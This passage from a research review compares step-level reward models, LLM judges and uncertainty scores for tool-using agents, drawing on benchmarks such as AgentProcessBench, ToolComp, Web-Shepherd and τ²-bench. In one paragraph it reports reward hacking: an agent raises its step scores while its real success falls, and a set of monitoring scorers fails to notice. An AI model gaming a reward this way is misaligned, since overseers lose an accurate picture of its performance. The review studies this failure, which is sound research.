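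The best judge scored 81.6%, close to the 84.1% rate at which new annotators matched the original labels, so step accuracy may have little room to improve. Based on the published shares of correct steps, a judge that approved every step would score roughly 63%, and eight of the eleven open models scored below that. On BFCL, where about three-quarters of the steps are correct, GPT-5.2 scored 71.6% and its reasoning version 64.9%, both lower than a judge that approved every step would score.

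First errors are harder to find, partly because the labels after an error are predictable. Suppose a 12-step run goes wrong at step 5 and every later step depends on the mistake. A judge that places the error at step 6 labels 11 of the 12 steps correctly but misses the first error. If the agent handles refunds, being one step late may mean that the system stops the agent after it pays instead of before.

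On the longest quarter of runs from each source, step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points and first-error accuracy by 11 to 22. The location of the first error also depended on the task. In HotpotQA and GAIA, the first error often occurred in the first step, such as a badly formed tool call or a hopeless search plan. In τ²-bench, it tended to come later, when an agent broke a policy or misunderstood a new request from the customer.

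#### Approval bias and neutral steps

Judges of agent runs are biased towards approval, as scorers are on mathematics. The best commercial judge and the best open one both gave +1 too often, and the open one did so more. Some judges made the opposite mistake and rejected correct steps by applying rules that did not exist.

Neutral steps were the hardest to label, and judges most often marked them as correct. The value of a search depends on whether the agent later uses what it finds, which may not be clear from the search alone. Only about one step in twenty is neutral, so these mistakes barely affect step accuracy, but they would matter more if the labels were used as training rewards.

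The share of correct steps is also a poor measure of an agent's ability. Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks of the five agents but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks. Stronger agents kept going and had more chances to make mistakes.

#### Choosing among eight attempts at GAIA

Fan and colleagues also tested whether step labels help a judge choose among eight attempts at a GAIA question. In their method, the judge first discards the attempts it classifies as failed, then uses the step labels to choose among the rest. The table compares this with using only the judge's verdict on the outcome. Majority voting scored 49.1%, and choosing a correct attempt whenever there was one would have scored 77.4%.

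| Judge | Outcome verdict alone | Two stages | Two stages, without carrying errors forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 56.6 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 56.6 | 58.5 | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 35.9 | 50.9 | not tested |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7 | 43.4 | not tested |

Step labels improved on the outcome verdict for every judge, but the numbers are small. The percentages are all consistent with a set of 53 questions. If that is the size of the set, the best result is 34 right answers against 26 for the vote, with the judge's outcome verdict adding four and the step labels another four. Two of the five judges did no better than the vote even with both stages.

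The last column tests the rule that every step depending on an earlier mistake also gets −1. If a ten-step attempt goes wrong at step 2 and every later step builds on the error, the rule leaves it with one good label instead of the nine it could otherwise have, so the share of good steps reflects how long the agent stayed on track. The rule also makes false alarms more harmful, because a judge that wrongly rejects step 2 will probably reject everything after it.

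That may explain why dropping the rule hurt the two stronger judges and slightly helped the weakest of the three. If there were 53 questions, however, the stronger judges got seven and three fewer right and the weakest got two more, and only the drop of seven is large enough to take seriously.

### What the two designs can show

The two sets suit different uses of a scorer. ToolPRMBench presents an action before its result is known, as it would appear to a system that must approve or block a refund. Judges on AgentProcessBench read the finished run. They are instructed to consider only what the agent knew at each step, but a later complaint from the customer could still reveal a mistake. AgentProcessBench scores may therefore overstate how well the same judges would do during a live run.

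One action in every ToolPRMBench pair is supposed to be correct, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a scorer can recognise that both actions are wrong or that both are acceptable. AgentProcessBench covers these cases because it labels each step separately. *Aligning Agents via Planning* uses pairs of whole trajectories, with labels that identify the better run but not where the worse one failed.

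AgentProcessBench also has the more reliable labels, because people made all of them. But the 20 judges that Fan and colleagues compared on it were all general models following a prompt. They also trained a judge on 800 of the labelled runs, which raised its step accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%, but the training data came from agent runs, not mathematics. Only the other set includes mathematics scorers, and its labels are doubtful.

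### The same training on mathematics and on agents

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained small judges with a method called TIPS. The judge reasons in writing, labels each step and predicts whether the attempt succeeded. It earns a reward only if that prediction is right, so the training data needs no step labels.

TIPS raised the F1 score of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, the mathematics test. It raised the same model's first-error accuracy from 43.7% to 49.1% on AgentProcessBench. For the version without built-in reasoning, the gains were 13.9 points on ProcessBench and 2.5 on AgentProcessBench. The gains are not strictly comparable because the two tests use different measures, but they were much larger on mathematics.

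Even the gains on agents are uncertain. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model improved from 41.5% to 46.0% with training, but the AgentProcessBench paper had already measured 46.0% for the untrained model. A difference in set-up therefore changed the score as much as the training did. The later paper also tested newer commercial models, including GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus, but only on mathematics.

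Fan, Cong and colleagues explain the gap with an inequality. Let D be whether the attempt succeeded, Y the true step labels, Z the judge's written reasoning, and R what the judge has understood before it starts to write. P is the judge's error rate in predicting D. Then

I(Z ; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − h(P) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side measures how much the judge's reasoning reveals about the step labels. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the outcome before the judge reasons. The second, h(P), is the entropy of an event with probability P, and it is small when the judge is usually right. The third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if the judge knew every step label.

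Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely at first, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the judge is wrong 10% of the time, which gives h(P) = 0.47. In mathematics, knowing which steps are valid nearly determines whether the answer is right, so the third term is close to 0 and the reasoning must contain at least about 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If an agent's step labels still leave an 80% chance of one outcome and a 20% chance of the other, the third term is 0.72. The lower limit is then −0.19, which tells us nothing because information cannot be negative.

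Step labels can leave much doubt because an agent may fail without taking any clearly wrong step. It may omit a necessary action, stop before it has enough evidence, or explore without making progress. A judge can learn to recognise such failures without learning to locate errors. This problem affects any method that derives step labels from outcomes, including the rollout labels and implicit rewards that worked on mathematics.

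### Checks without a judge

Agents can also succeed despite clearly wrong steps. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Prefix Executability*, using tasks from BFCL, ToolSandbox and τ³-bench, a later version of τ²-bench. A program replays each run and finds the first call that cannot be carried out, for example because an argument has the wrong form or the agent has skipped a required earlier step. This method uses no language model, which could misjudge a step, and no single reference solution, so an unusual but valid route gets full credit.

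A GPT-5.4 agent following an unchecked plan completed 94% of the BFCL tasks, but only 47% of its runs were free of invalid calls. At least 47% of its runs must therefore have completed the task despite an invalid call. When a verifier checked the plan before the agent acted, the share of runs without invalid calls rose to 94%.

As these figures show, the rule that one wrong step ruins the attempt fits this kind of task badly. A scorer trained on the outcomes of such runs would learn to penalise invalid calls very little. That may be acceptable when the tool rejects the call and nothing happens, but not when each failed attempt costs money or leaves a record half changed.

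The program's checks are exact, but they cover only whether a call can run. A person or a learned judge still has to decide whether the call is right.

### Later tests on computer use

Some newer test sets cover agents that operate ordinary software through its screen. CUAStepBench (*SeekJudge*, 2026) has 278 tasks across 177 applications and about 5,000 human step labels. Only about 500 of the labels mark errors, so a judge that approved every step would be right 90% of the time. *SeekJudge* therefore reports F1 on the error steps, which would be zero for such a judge. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), whose runs can last hundreds of steps, also compares judges with human labels by a form of F1. Step accuracy, which is reported on AgentProcessBench, can be high for a judge that approves everything when most steps are correct.

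CUAStepBench deliberately keeps cases on which automatic judges had low confidence, and people find them hard too. A human expert who judged whether whole runs had succeeded reached an F1 of 82.2 against the official verdicts. Some of an automatic judge's apparent errors on such cases may therefore reflect reasonable disagreement about what counts as success.

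## Experiments that use step scores to guide or train agents

Several groups have trained step scorers on agents' own runs and measured whether the agents then complete more tasks. Most report gains, some large. How useful these gains are in practice depends on how the system uses the scores. Some systems run the whole task many times and keep the best attempt, while others have the agent propose several actions and carry out only the best one. In mathematics this choice mainly affects how much computing is needed, but an agent that handles refunds may issue a refund on every attempt if it runs the whole task many times.

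### Rerunning whole tasks

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest counterpart to the mathematics experiments. Its 485 questions each require several dependent tool calls, and people verified the final answers. One example used to guide the question writing requires finding every country's meat consumption and heart-attack rate, then calculating the correlation between them. The 11 tools include web search, Python, a calculator, weather records and stock prices. In the later version of *ToolComp*, which covers 20 models, the frontier models averaged 55%.

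To train the scorers, the team had Llama 3.1 8B attempt other, machine-written questions. GPT-4o checked each step and rewrote the ones it judged faulty. The team trained the step scorer on 14,932 pairs of a faulty step and its rewrite, and the outcome scorer on 11,654 pairs of an original attempt and its corrected version. Both scorers started from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

The solver then made 50 attempts at each ToolComp question, and each scorer picked one attempt from each random set of 30. When the solver was the ordinary Llama model, the step scorer's choice was right 42.65% of the time and the outcome scorer's 23.89%. With a solver fine-tuned on the corrected attempts, the step scorer reached 60.25%, which was about 11 points ahead of the outcome scorer and close to the best any scorer could have done with those attempts. Additional training data helped the step scorer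 most on the 62 questions that need nine to twelve steps.

These gains are larger than almost all the gains in the mathematics experiments, but they depend heavily on how the system combines the step scores. The table gives the step scorer's accuracy with the fine-tuned solver under four rules for combining the scores.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 60.25% |
| Average | 25.74% |
| Minimum | 23.68% |
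| Product | 23.06% |

The outcome scorer reached about 49% on the same attempts, so the step scorer would have done much worse under three of the four rules. The maximum is an odd rule for a process reward model, because one excellent step gives an attempt full credit whatever happens in the others. A refund attempt with a perfect order look-up and a $65 payment would score as well as a correct one. Nath and colleagues explain that the minimum and the average penalise attempts that recover from a mistake, while the product favours short attempts. They also found that the highest score in the chosen attempts tended to be on a late step. The maximum may therefore work partly because it detects a good ending, which is close to what an outcome scorer does.

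The size of the lead is also uncertain. The team tried four ways of labelling steps and compared them on the ToolComp questions themselves, with results from 45.70% to 60.25%. The main comparison uses the best of the four, and the worst would have scored below the outcome scorer. The outcome scorer was also trained on unusual labels, which marked an original attempt as the worse of its pair whenever GPT-4o had changed a step, even if the attempt's final answer was right. Outcome scorers in mathematics are usually trained on whether the final answer is correct, and one trained that way might have done better here.

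In one of the labelling comparisons, accuracy was 60.25% when the scorer saw each tool's output before scoring the step and 55.43% when it did not. A system that has to approve a payment in advance cannot see the output, so it would have to use the method that gave the lower accuracy.

ToolComp also used human labels for 1,731 steps in a separate test, where general-purpose models had to choose between an agent's faulty step and a person's correction. The best model, o1-preview, chose the correction about 80% of the time. The models had the most trouble with steps 60% to 80% of the way through a task, where an agent typically has to combine the outputs of earlier tools. Nobody tested the trained step scorer on these labels, so its success at choosing answers does not show that it identified the faulty steps.

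The gains were much smaller for *SCI-PRM*, an 8-billion-parameter scorer for scientific questions that require web searches or code. Its data contain about 17,800 trajectories with 86,000 labelled steps. When it chose among several attempts by a model of the same size, it beat a majority vote over eight attempts by 1.8 points on BioProBench (laboratory protocols), 2.1 on Mol-Instructions (proteins and molecules) and 1.5 on ChemBench (chemistry). The main ToolComp comparison does not include a vote, so a vote alone might have produced part of its large gain.

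### Choosing an action before carrying it out

A scorer can also compare proposed actions while the task is still in progress. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) argue in *Web-Shepherd* that web agents need this, because an agent that tries eight times to book a flight may buy tickets it cannot return.

People wrote instructions for real websites and demonstrated how to carry them out. Language models then proposed other actions at each step, and a filter removed those that looked equally valid. This produced about 40,000 pairs of a good and a bad action. None of the bad actions had to be carried out, so collecting the data did not require a way to reset the websites.

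Web-Shepherd first writes a checklist of subgoals for the task. For each proposed action, it writes a short critique and estimates whether each of the L items is complete, in progress or not done. The score is

r = (1/L) Σₖ [ Pₖ(complete) + ½ Pₖ(in progress) ].

Suppose the refund checklist has four items: find the order, check the policy, get the customer's confirmation and issue the refund. If the first two are certainly complete, the third has a 60% chance of being in progress and the fourth has not begun, the score is (1 + 1 + 0.3 + 0) / 4, or about 0.58. An agent that skips the confirmation cannot earn a full score, even if it refunds the right amount.

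Kim and colleagues tested the scorer on 165 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a forum and a map service. At each turn the agent proposed five actions and carried out the one with the highest score. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Scorer | GPT-4o-mini as agent | GPT-4o as agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted, no checklist | 15.8 | not tested |
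| GPT-4o-mini, prompted, with checklist | 24.2 | 26.7 |
| Web-Shepherd, 3B | 32.1 | 37.0 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | 34.6 | 39.4 |

With the 8-billion-parameter scorer, the weaker agent completed 18 more tasks and the stronger one 13 more than with no scorer. A prompted general model was a poor substitute. When it scored without a checklist, the weaker agent completed 13 fewer tasks than with no scorer, and even when it had one, GPT-4o completed eight fewer. The extra computation at each turn is five proposals and five written evaluations. The team estimates that running its scorer costs about a tenth as much as using GPT-4o-mini instead.

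In a separate test with stored web pages, the same scorer had to choose the demonstrated action from five candidates. It chose correctly at every step in 85% of the simulated-website tasks, but in live use the agent still failed about two-thirds of its tasks. One difference is that the stored test always includes a good action, while a live agent may propose five bad ones. The scorer also made mistakes, such as giving a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the needed information, or writing a checklist that called for a filter the website did not have.

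Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained a Llama agent with 3 billion parameters using step scores, and also used step scores to choose among 16 proposed actions per turn in ALFWorld, the simulated household. After one round of training, choosing by score raised success on 134 unfamiliar tasks from 73.9% to 84.3%. After three rounds, it raised success only from 88.1% to 91.0%, or four more tasks.

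In long information searches, the record of searches and web pages may become too long for a scorer to handle well. In *PRInTS*, Lee, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to score candidate steps and to summarise the record so far. It scores steps on how informative a tool call is likely to be and how well the agent has interpreted earlier results. They report that choosing steps by these scores improved several agents on GAIA and two other sets of search questions, including agents already specialised for searching. The summary makes long runs manageable, but the scorer cannot catch an error if the summary omits the fact that reveals it. In the refund case, for example, the scorer could not tell that $65 is wrong if the summary left out the $40 price.

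Scorers can also send written feedback to an agent during a run instead of choosing among its proposals. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini revise any action that scored lower than the previous one. This raised success from 23.6% to 27.9%, less than half the gain from choosing among five proposals. For software agents, Qiu and colleagues cite the SWE-PRM system as evidence that commercial models can be useful step scorers without special training.

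Scoring before execution saves time when tools are slow. Some of the scientific tools behind *SCI-PRM* send requests to remote databases, and checking a step by running them took almost five minutes on average in one test. The scorer took 0.76 seconds without running anything. It judged 76% of these steps correctly, compared with 86% for an untrained model that could run the tool and 51% for the same model without the tool. Losing ten points of accuracy may be acceptable when the step is a slow database query, but probably not when it is a refund.

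### Searching through copies of the environment

A beam search keeps several unfinished attempts instead of choosing one action, so an agent needs a separate copy of the environment for each attempt. If one branch puts a kettle in the shopping basket, the basket in the other branches must stay empty.

*AgentPRM*, by Xi, Liao and colleagues, reports such searches in three simulated environments. In WebShop, an agent finds and buys a product on a simulated shopping site; in BabyAI, it moves objects around a grid; and in TextCraft, it crafts items from the game Minecraft. The agents were small Qwen models. To train the scorer, the team let the agent attempt each training task 16 times.

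The scorer learns both the chance of success after a step, which the team calls promise, and the change in that chance, which it calls progress. If Mₜ is the scorer's output after step t and Qₜ is its training label, the loss for one step is

½ (Mₜ − Qₜ)² + β [ (Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Qₜ − Qₜ₋₁) ]².

Suppose the labels for two successive steps are 0.5 and 0.7. A scorer that returns 0.6 and 0.8 and one that returns 0.4 and 0.8 are both off by 0.1 at each step. The first gets the change between steps exactly right, but the other doubles it, so the second term penalises it. With β set to 1, the two terms have equal weights apart from the factor of one half. Results fell when the team removed the second term.

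The labels come from temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Each label combines the final outcome of the run with the scorer's current estimates for the later steps, so labeling doesn't require restarting the environment mid-task. Rollout labels required 1.9 times as much generated text on WebShop and 2.8 times as much on BabyAI, and the scorers trained on them did slightly worse.

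The table shows results for the largest search, which kept eight attempts going and considered eight actions from each. The first results column shows the better of two fine-tuned agents that worked without a scorer. The "value only" scorer was trained to estimate promise but not progress.

| Environment | Agent | No scorer | Outcome scorer | Value only | Promise and progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
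| WebShop | 0.5B | 39.0 | 8.0 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| WebShop | 3B | 48.0 | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI | 0.5B | 54.4 | 78.8 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| BabyAI | 3B | 67.4 | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| TextCraft | 0.5B | 32.9 | 27.8 | 26.8 | 32.9 |
| TextCraft | 3B | 36.0 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |

With the larger agent, the new scorer beat the outcome scorer by 6 to 19 points. Each environment has only about 100 test tasks, so the small differences could be due to chance, but the largest ones are unlikely to be. The search requires considerable computation because it covers up to 64 actions per turn, and an agent in BabyAI or TextCraft may take 20 turns.

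Xi and colleagues also tested their method on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, so its effects on mathematics and agents can be compared more directly than usual. With the same 3-billion-parameter model and the same search size, their step scorer reached 73.4% and the outcome scorer 72.9%. The step scorer's advantage was half a point on mathematics and 19 points on WebShop, so in this case the same training method helped more with agents than with mathematics. This may be because an outcome scorer learns only from finished attempts, and a partial shopping trip resembles a finished one less than a partial derivation resembles a full one.

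The method's progress term scores the agent fairly only if the same action always produces the same result. That is true in these simulated worlds, but customers can respond differently to the same action. Choudhury considers beam search impractical for agents in general because they cannot predict how an outside system will respond.

To use such a search, a company would need a simulator, a copy of the live system or a reliable way to undo actions. In web browsing, the back button partly undoes actions, and Xi and colleagues use it to illustrate how easily a web agent can recover from a bad click. For refunds, the search would need copies of both the database and a simulated customer, as rollout labels do. ToolComp avoids the problem because its tools mostly look things up or calculate, so repeating a call does no damage.

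An agent that chooses among proposed actions doesn't need copies of its environment while it works, but training may still require them. Choudhury's scorer learned from thousands of practice runs in ALFWorld. In another experiment, he started half of the training from points that a stronger agent had reached, and success after the first round rose from 73.9% to 82%. Such restarts are simple in a text game but much harder with a payment system. Web-Shepherd is the only scorer described here whose training data clearly avoided restarts, because people supplied the demonstrations and the bad actions were proposed but never carried out.

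### Training agents on step scores

Step scores can also train the agent itself, so that it needs no scorer after training. Choudhury trained the scorer and the agent in turn. In each round, the agent made many practice runs, the scorer learned to predict the average outcome after each action, and reinforcement learning then trained the agent to choose actions with high scores. Success in ALFWorld rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% over three rounds, a total gain of 31 of the 134 test tasks. But Choudhury did not train a comparable agent on outcome rewards alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from scoring steps and how much from practice.

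The same experiments produced reward hacking like that seen in mathematics. With a scorer trained on 10,000 practice runs, the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70% while its step scores kept rising. Choudhury tried to detect the problem by training several scorers on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree when the agent began to exploit one, but all their scores rose together. The only reliable warning was the actual success rate, which is easy to measure in a simulated household but hard to measure for refunds.

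Where nobody can check outcomes automatically, agents may be able to learn from records of good work instead, such as thousands of refunds that a shop's staff handled well. Choudhury also trained a scorer to distinguish an expert's actions from the agent's own, using 10,000 demonstrations and no outcome rewards. After two rounds, the agent completed 86.6% of the tasks, compared with 63.4% for an agent that only imitated the same demonstrations. However, the expert was another trained model, and the agent still had to practise in the simulator.

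*SCI-PRM* includes a comparison with outcome scoring. The table shows the accuracy of the same 8-billion-parameter model before training and after reinforcement learning with each type of scorer.

| Test | Before training | Outcome scorer | Step scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioProBench | 61.0 | 68.7 | 69.6 |
| ChemBench | 60.1 | 65.2 | 68.9 |
| Mol-Instructions | 37.5 | 40.2 | 54.6 |

On BioProBench, outcome scores produced nearly all of the improvement, and step scores added less than a point. On Mol-Instructions, the step scorer was 14.4 points better than the outcome scorer. Familiarity may explain some of this difference, because some of the questions behind the step scorer's training data came from Mol-Instructions, though from a separate part than the test used. The developers do not list BioProBench as a source. The outcome scorer was also a learned model. All these questions have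 answer keys, so a program could have rewarded correct answers directly, as DeepSeek did for mathematics, but the comparison does not include that simpler option.

A learned score can train agents better than a direct check when the check is crude. *SWE-RM* trains a model to score software agents' work without running the code. Agents trained with this model solved 3 percentage points more of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repairs, than agents trained on feedback from running the code. This result compares a learned score with execution, so it does not show whether the score should apply to steps or to whole attempts. *SWE-RM* also reports that a scorer used for training must classify attempts accurately and be well calibrated, as well as rank them well.

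A shop could check many refunds by comparing the final database with the correct one, and Yang and colleagues consider such observable changes useful for setting rewards. They warn that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. This is a reason to use outcome checks wherever they exist and to add step scores for what the database cannot show, such as whether the customer confirmed the refund. No experiment described here tests that combination on a customer-service agent. Web-Shepherd and *PRInTS* leave training agents to later work because of the computation it requires.

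### Where the gains shrink or disappear

Most of these studies introduce a new scorer and test it in environments that suit it, so their less successful results are especially useful. Several of these results appear when the agent, the environment or the tools change.

The weakest agent sometimes gained nothing from search. In TextCraft, the smallest Qwen agent reached 32.9% with the largest search and the best scorer. The same model fine-tuned on its own successful attempts also reached 32.9%, with one attempt per task. The search presumably had too few good actions to choose from. A wider search can also reduce success when the scorer is poor. With the outcome scorer in WebShop, the same agent's success rate fell from 19.5% to 8.0% as the search grew from two attempts to eight. A basic fine-tuned version with no scorer reached 30.5%.

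Stronger agents also gained less in some cases. On ToolComp, the step scorer's lead over the outcome scorer shrank from 19 points to 11 after fine-tuning improved the solver. In ALFWorld, the benefit of choosing among 16 actions fell from about 10 points to 3 as the agent improved, partly because fewer failures were left to correct. Web-Shepherd improved GPT-4o overall, but on GitLab, a website for software projects, the number of tasks GPT-4o completed fell from 18 to 15 out of 32. The weaker GPT-4o-mini improved there from 11 to 13. These differences are too small to prove much, but they don't show that the scorer helps on every kind of website.

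The benefit can disappear when the tools change. Web-Shepherd's scorer did no better than guessing on the tool calls in ToolPRMBench, so a scorer trained on website clicks may judge file commands or refund calls poorly.

Nearly all the agents in these experiments were also small or are now old. Most had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the larger ones were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. *SWE-RM* is among the few papers that report results for strong agents. Its scorer raised one coding model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0% and a stronger model's from 67.0% to 74.6%. The gain was smaller for the stronger model, but the scorer still removed nearly a quarter of its failures.

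## Tests of uncertainty scores on agent runs

The step scorers in the last section needed thousands of practice runs or labelled actions before they could guide an agent. An uncertainty score from the agent itself needs neither, so it would be an easier way to decide when an agent should stop or ask for help. In 2026 several groups tested whether such scores predict success on tool-using tasks. Most of the scores predict it weakly, the best score changes from one model or task to the next, and some of the better results may reflect little more than the length of the run.

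### Token probabilities and stated confidence in customer service

Oh and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and the open model Kimi K2.5 on 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks from τ²-bench. For each run, they separately averaged the negative log probability of the agent's tokens, the entropy at each token, and the confidence the agent stated at each turn. The table shows how well each average separated successful runs from failed ones, measured by AUROC.

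| Agent and tasks | Tasks completed | Token probability | Entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, shop | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi K2.5, shop | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

The last row means little, because Kimi failed only about four telecom tasks. The scores correlated significantly with success only for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks. Each agent attempted each task once, so the differences between the three scores are also uncertain.

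Tracking the scores through a run did not help distinguish successful runs from failed ones. On average, uncertainty changed in much the same way in both, and late in telecom runs it fell faster in the failures. An agent that has settled on the wrong cause of a phone fault may well become surer with each step it takes to fix it. Oh and colleagues think part of the problem is that an average treats all actions alike. They propose a score that falls when the agent learns something from a customer or a tool and rises otherwise, but they have not tested it.

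These scores cover only the agent's actions, although the customer's replies also affect the result. Oh and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of replies in τ²-bench from the probabilities that the agent's model assigned to the customer's words, given the conversation. Another language model plays the customer in τ²-bench, so they could compare these estimates with the probabilities from the model that wrote the replies, and the two differed markedly. The simulated customer has private instructions, so the model playing the customer may assign a high probability to a demand for a replacement lamp when the agent's model assigns it a low one.

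A separate model, prompted to predict the next message as an impartial observer, came closer in many cases. But a closer estimate isn't clearly better, since a shop's monitoring system has no access to a customer's private intentions either, and the agent's surprise may be a fair measure of its uncertainty. Nobody has yet shown that adding either estimate to the score improves the prediction of failure.

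### Agreement among repeated runs

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared three families of scores using five models and four datasets. The models ranged from Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters to the much stronger MiniMax-M3, and attempted 200 multi-turn BFCL tasks and 278 shop, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench.

The first family of scores uses the token probabilities of the agent's actions. The second uses the model's answer when asked, after its last action, whether it completed the task. The third measures agreement between the original run and three more attempts by the agent at the same task. Agreement can mean using the same tools, ending with compatible messages, or reaching what another model judges to be the same outcome.

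| Score | Extra runs per task | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| The model's own verdict | 0 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement on actions | 3 | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement on final message | 3 | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Agreement on outcome, as judged by a model | 3 | 0.686 | 0.868 |

The averages use the best variant of each score for each model and dataset, which favours scores with many variants. Token probabilities had twelve variants and still ranked second to last. Judged agreement had only one, so comparing its average of 0.686 with the others understates how well it did.

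Self-assessment did best on BFCL, where the probability the model gave to the word "True" had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85. On the airline tasks, the AUROC of the same score ranged from 0.23 to 0.66. The best agreement score beat the best self-assessment score on the airline tasks for all five models, but with only 50 tasks, the difference was statistically clear for just one model.

#### The rule for combining turns

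The results for token probabilities depended heavily on how the turns were combined. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, the average probability over all turns had an AUROC of 0.73, while the probability of the first turn alone had 0.23. *Deep Think with Confidence* filtered attempts at mathematics problems by their least confident stretch. The corresponding rule for an agent uses its least confident turn. With GPT-4o mini, one version of this rule had an AUROC of 0.72 on shop tasks and 0.24 on telecom tasks. A company that tuned the rule on shop tasks and reused it for telecom would therefore send the wrong runs to a person.

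Of the 240 results for token probabilities, 91 were below 0.5. Most of these could be due to chance, but 21 had 95% intervals entirely below 0.5.

Bouchard and Chauhan also tried several formulas modelled on SAUP, which gives more weight to uncertain steps when the agent seems to have strayed. On τ²-bench these formulas averaged about 0.43, against 0.53 for the best fixed rule, which used the probability of the last turn. They call the formulas controls, not a replication, because the recordings from these tasks had neither the separate thoughts nor the hand-labelled runs that SAUP uses. The result is a reason to doubt that weights based on text distance make up for weak action probabilities, but it doesn't show how SAUP itself would perform.

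#### When an agent repeats its mistakes

Agreement has a different weakness, because an agent can make the same mistake every time. On τ²-bench, the judging model found the same outcome in 95% of pairs where both runs succeeded, 22% where only one succeeded, and 40% where both failed. Qwen2.5-7B failed all four attempts at 31 of the 50 airline tasks, and for this model most of the agreement scores on actions were worse than guessing.

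Measuring agreement also requires complete runs. Bouchard and Chauhan tested a less demanding version with GPT-4o mini on airline tasks, in which the model redrafted only its next action at each point and none of the redrafts were executed. The best AUROC was 0.59. Complete runs provide more information because they show the consequences of a different choice, but repeating them on a live account could issue four refunds.

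### Confidence that hardly moves

An agent that might need to stop partway through a task needs a reliable forecast of success at that point. Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step for the probability that the task would succeed, and compared these estimates with the outcomes. In their first experiment, Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions with a search tool, taking at most six steps per question, and got 65.7% right.

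The agent's stated probability of success was on average 17 points too low at step 1 and 32 points too high at step 6. These gaps and the success rates imply that its average forecast hardly changed, from about 49% at step 1 to about 45% at step 6. All 300 runs reached step 1, but only 15 were still going at step 6, and two of those succeeded. Easy questions had dropped out by then, and the agent did not treat its slow progress as a sign of likely failure.

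This drift is not visible in the calibration error over all 954 forecasts, which was 0.125, because that figure combines early forecasts that were too low with a smaller number of late ones that were too high. Correcting all the forecasts with one rule reduced the error to 0.028, which looks excellent, but left the late forecasts about as overconfident as before. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting the average gap between forecast and outcome at each step, with its sign, even where few runs remain.

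They repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, on the same questions. They also tested two smaller models on ALFWorld, the simulated household, where an agent could take up to 50 steps. In the table, a positive gap means the forecast was too high. For ALFWorld, "early" means the first ten steps and "late" the last ten.

| Task and model | Success rate | Early gap (points) | Late gap (points) |
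|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 65.7% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

Late forecasts were too high in all four cases, while early forecasts were too low in some and too high in others. Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen but was worse calibrated. Gemini's figure for late steps comes from only 13 forecasts because it usually finished in two or three steps.

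The ALFWorld agents also stated their confidence in each action, and it was too low throughout. Qwen's was 22.5 points too low early on and 31.1 points too low at the end. The size of this gap depends on the definition of a correct step. Lin and colleagues counted any action that did not take the agent further from its goal, so even a useless action could pass, and a stricter definition would make the gap smaller. Still, a company could not assume that both kinds of confidence needed the same adjustment.

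#### Multiplying confidences in practice

The ALFWorld runs also directly test the theory that calibrated steps do not guarantee a calibrated estimate for the whole run. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the actual success rates of the first 20 steps gives 49%, but 62% of runs got through those steps without an error. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. As expected, errors clustered in the same runs, so the product was too low. The theoretical limit on the difference was fairly informative at step 20, at 23 points, but too loose to be informative at step 50, at 76 points.

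In another experiment, a model answered chains of four unrelated questions from GSM8K or from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Its stated confidences had calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers, but multiplying them to estimate the chance that a whole chain was correct gave errors of 0.36 to 0.53. In the one setting where errors were measurably linked, which used GSM8K, overconfidence on single answers raised this estimate by 47 points, while the links between errors accounted for only about 5. The problem occurred even on arithmetic questions with exact answers, so it is not peculiar to agents. Both experiments suggest correcting the confidence in single steps first, but the links between errors also matter in long agent runs.

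### When a score measures the length of the run

A product of step confidences shrinks with every step, so it partly measures the length of the run. Struggling agents often continue until they reach the step limit, so long runs tend to fail. The product will then be lower for failed runs even if the agent's confidence per step is the same in every run.

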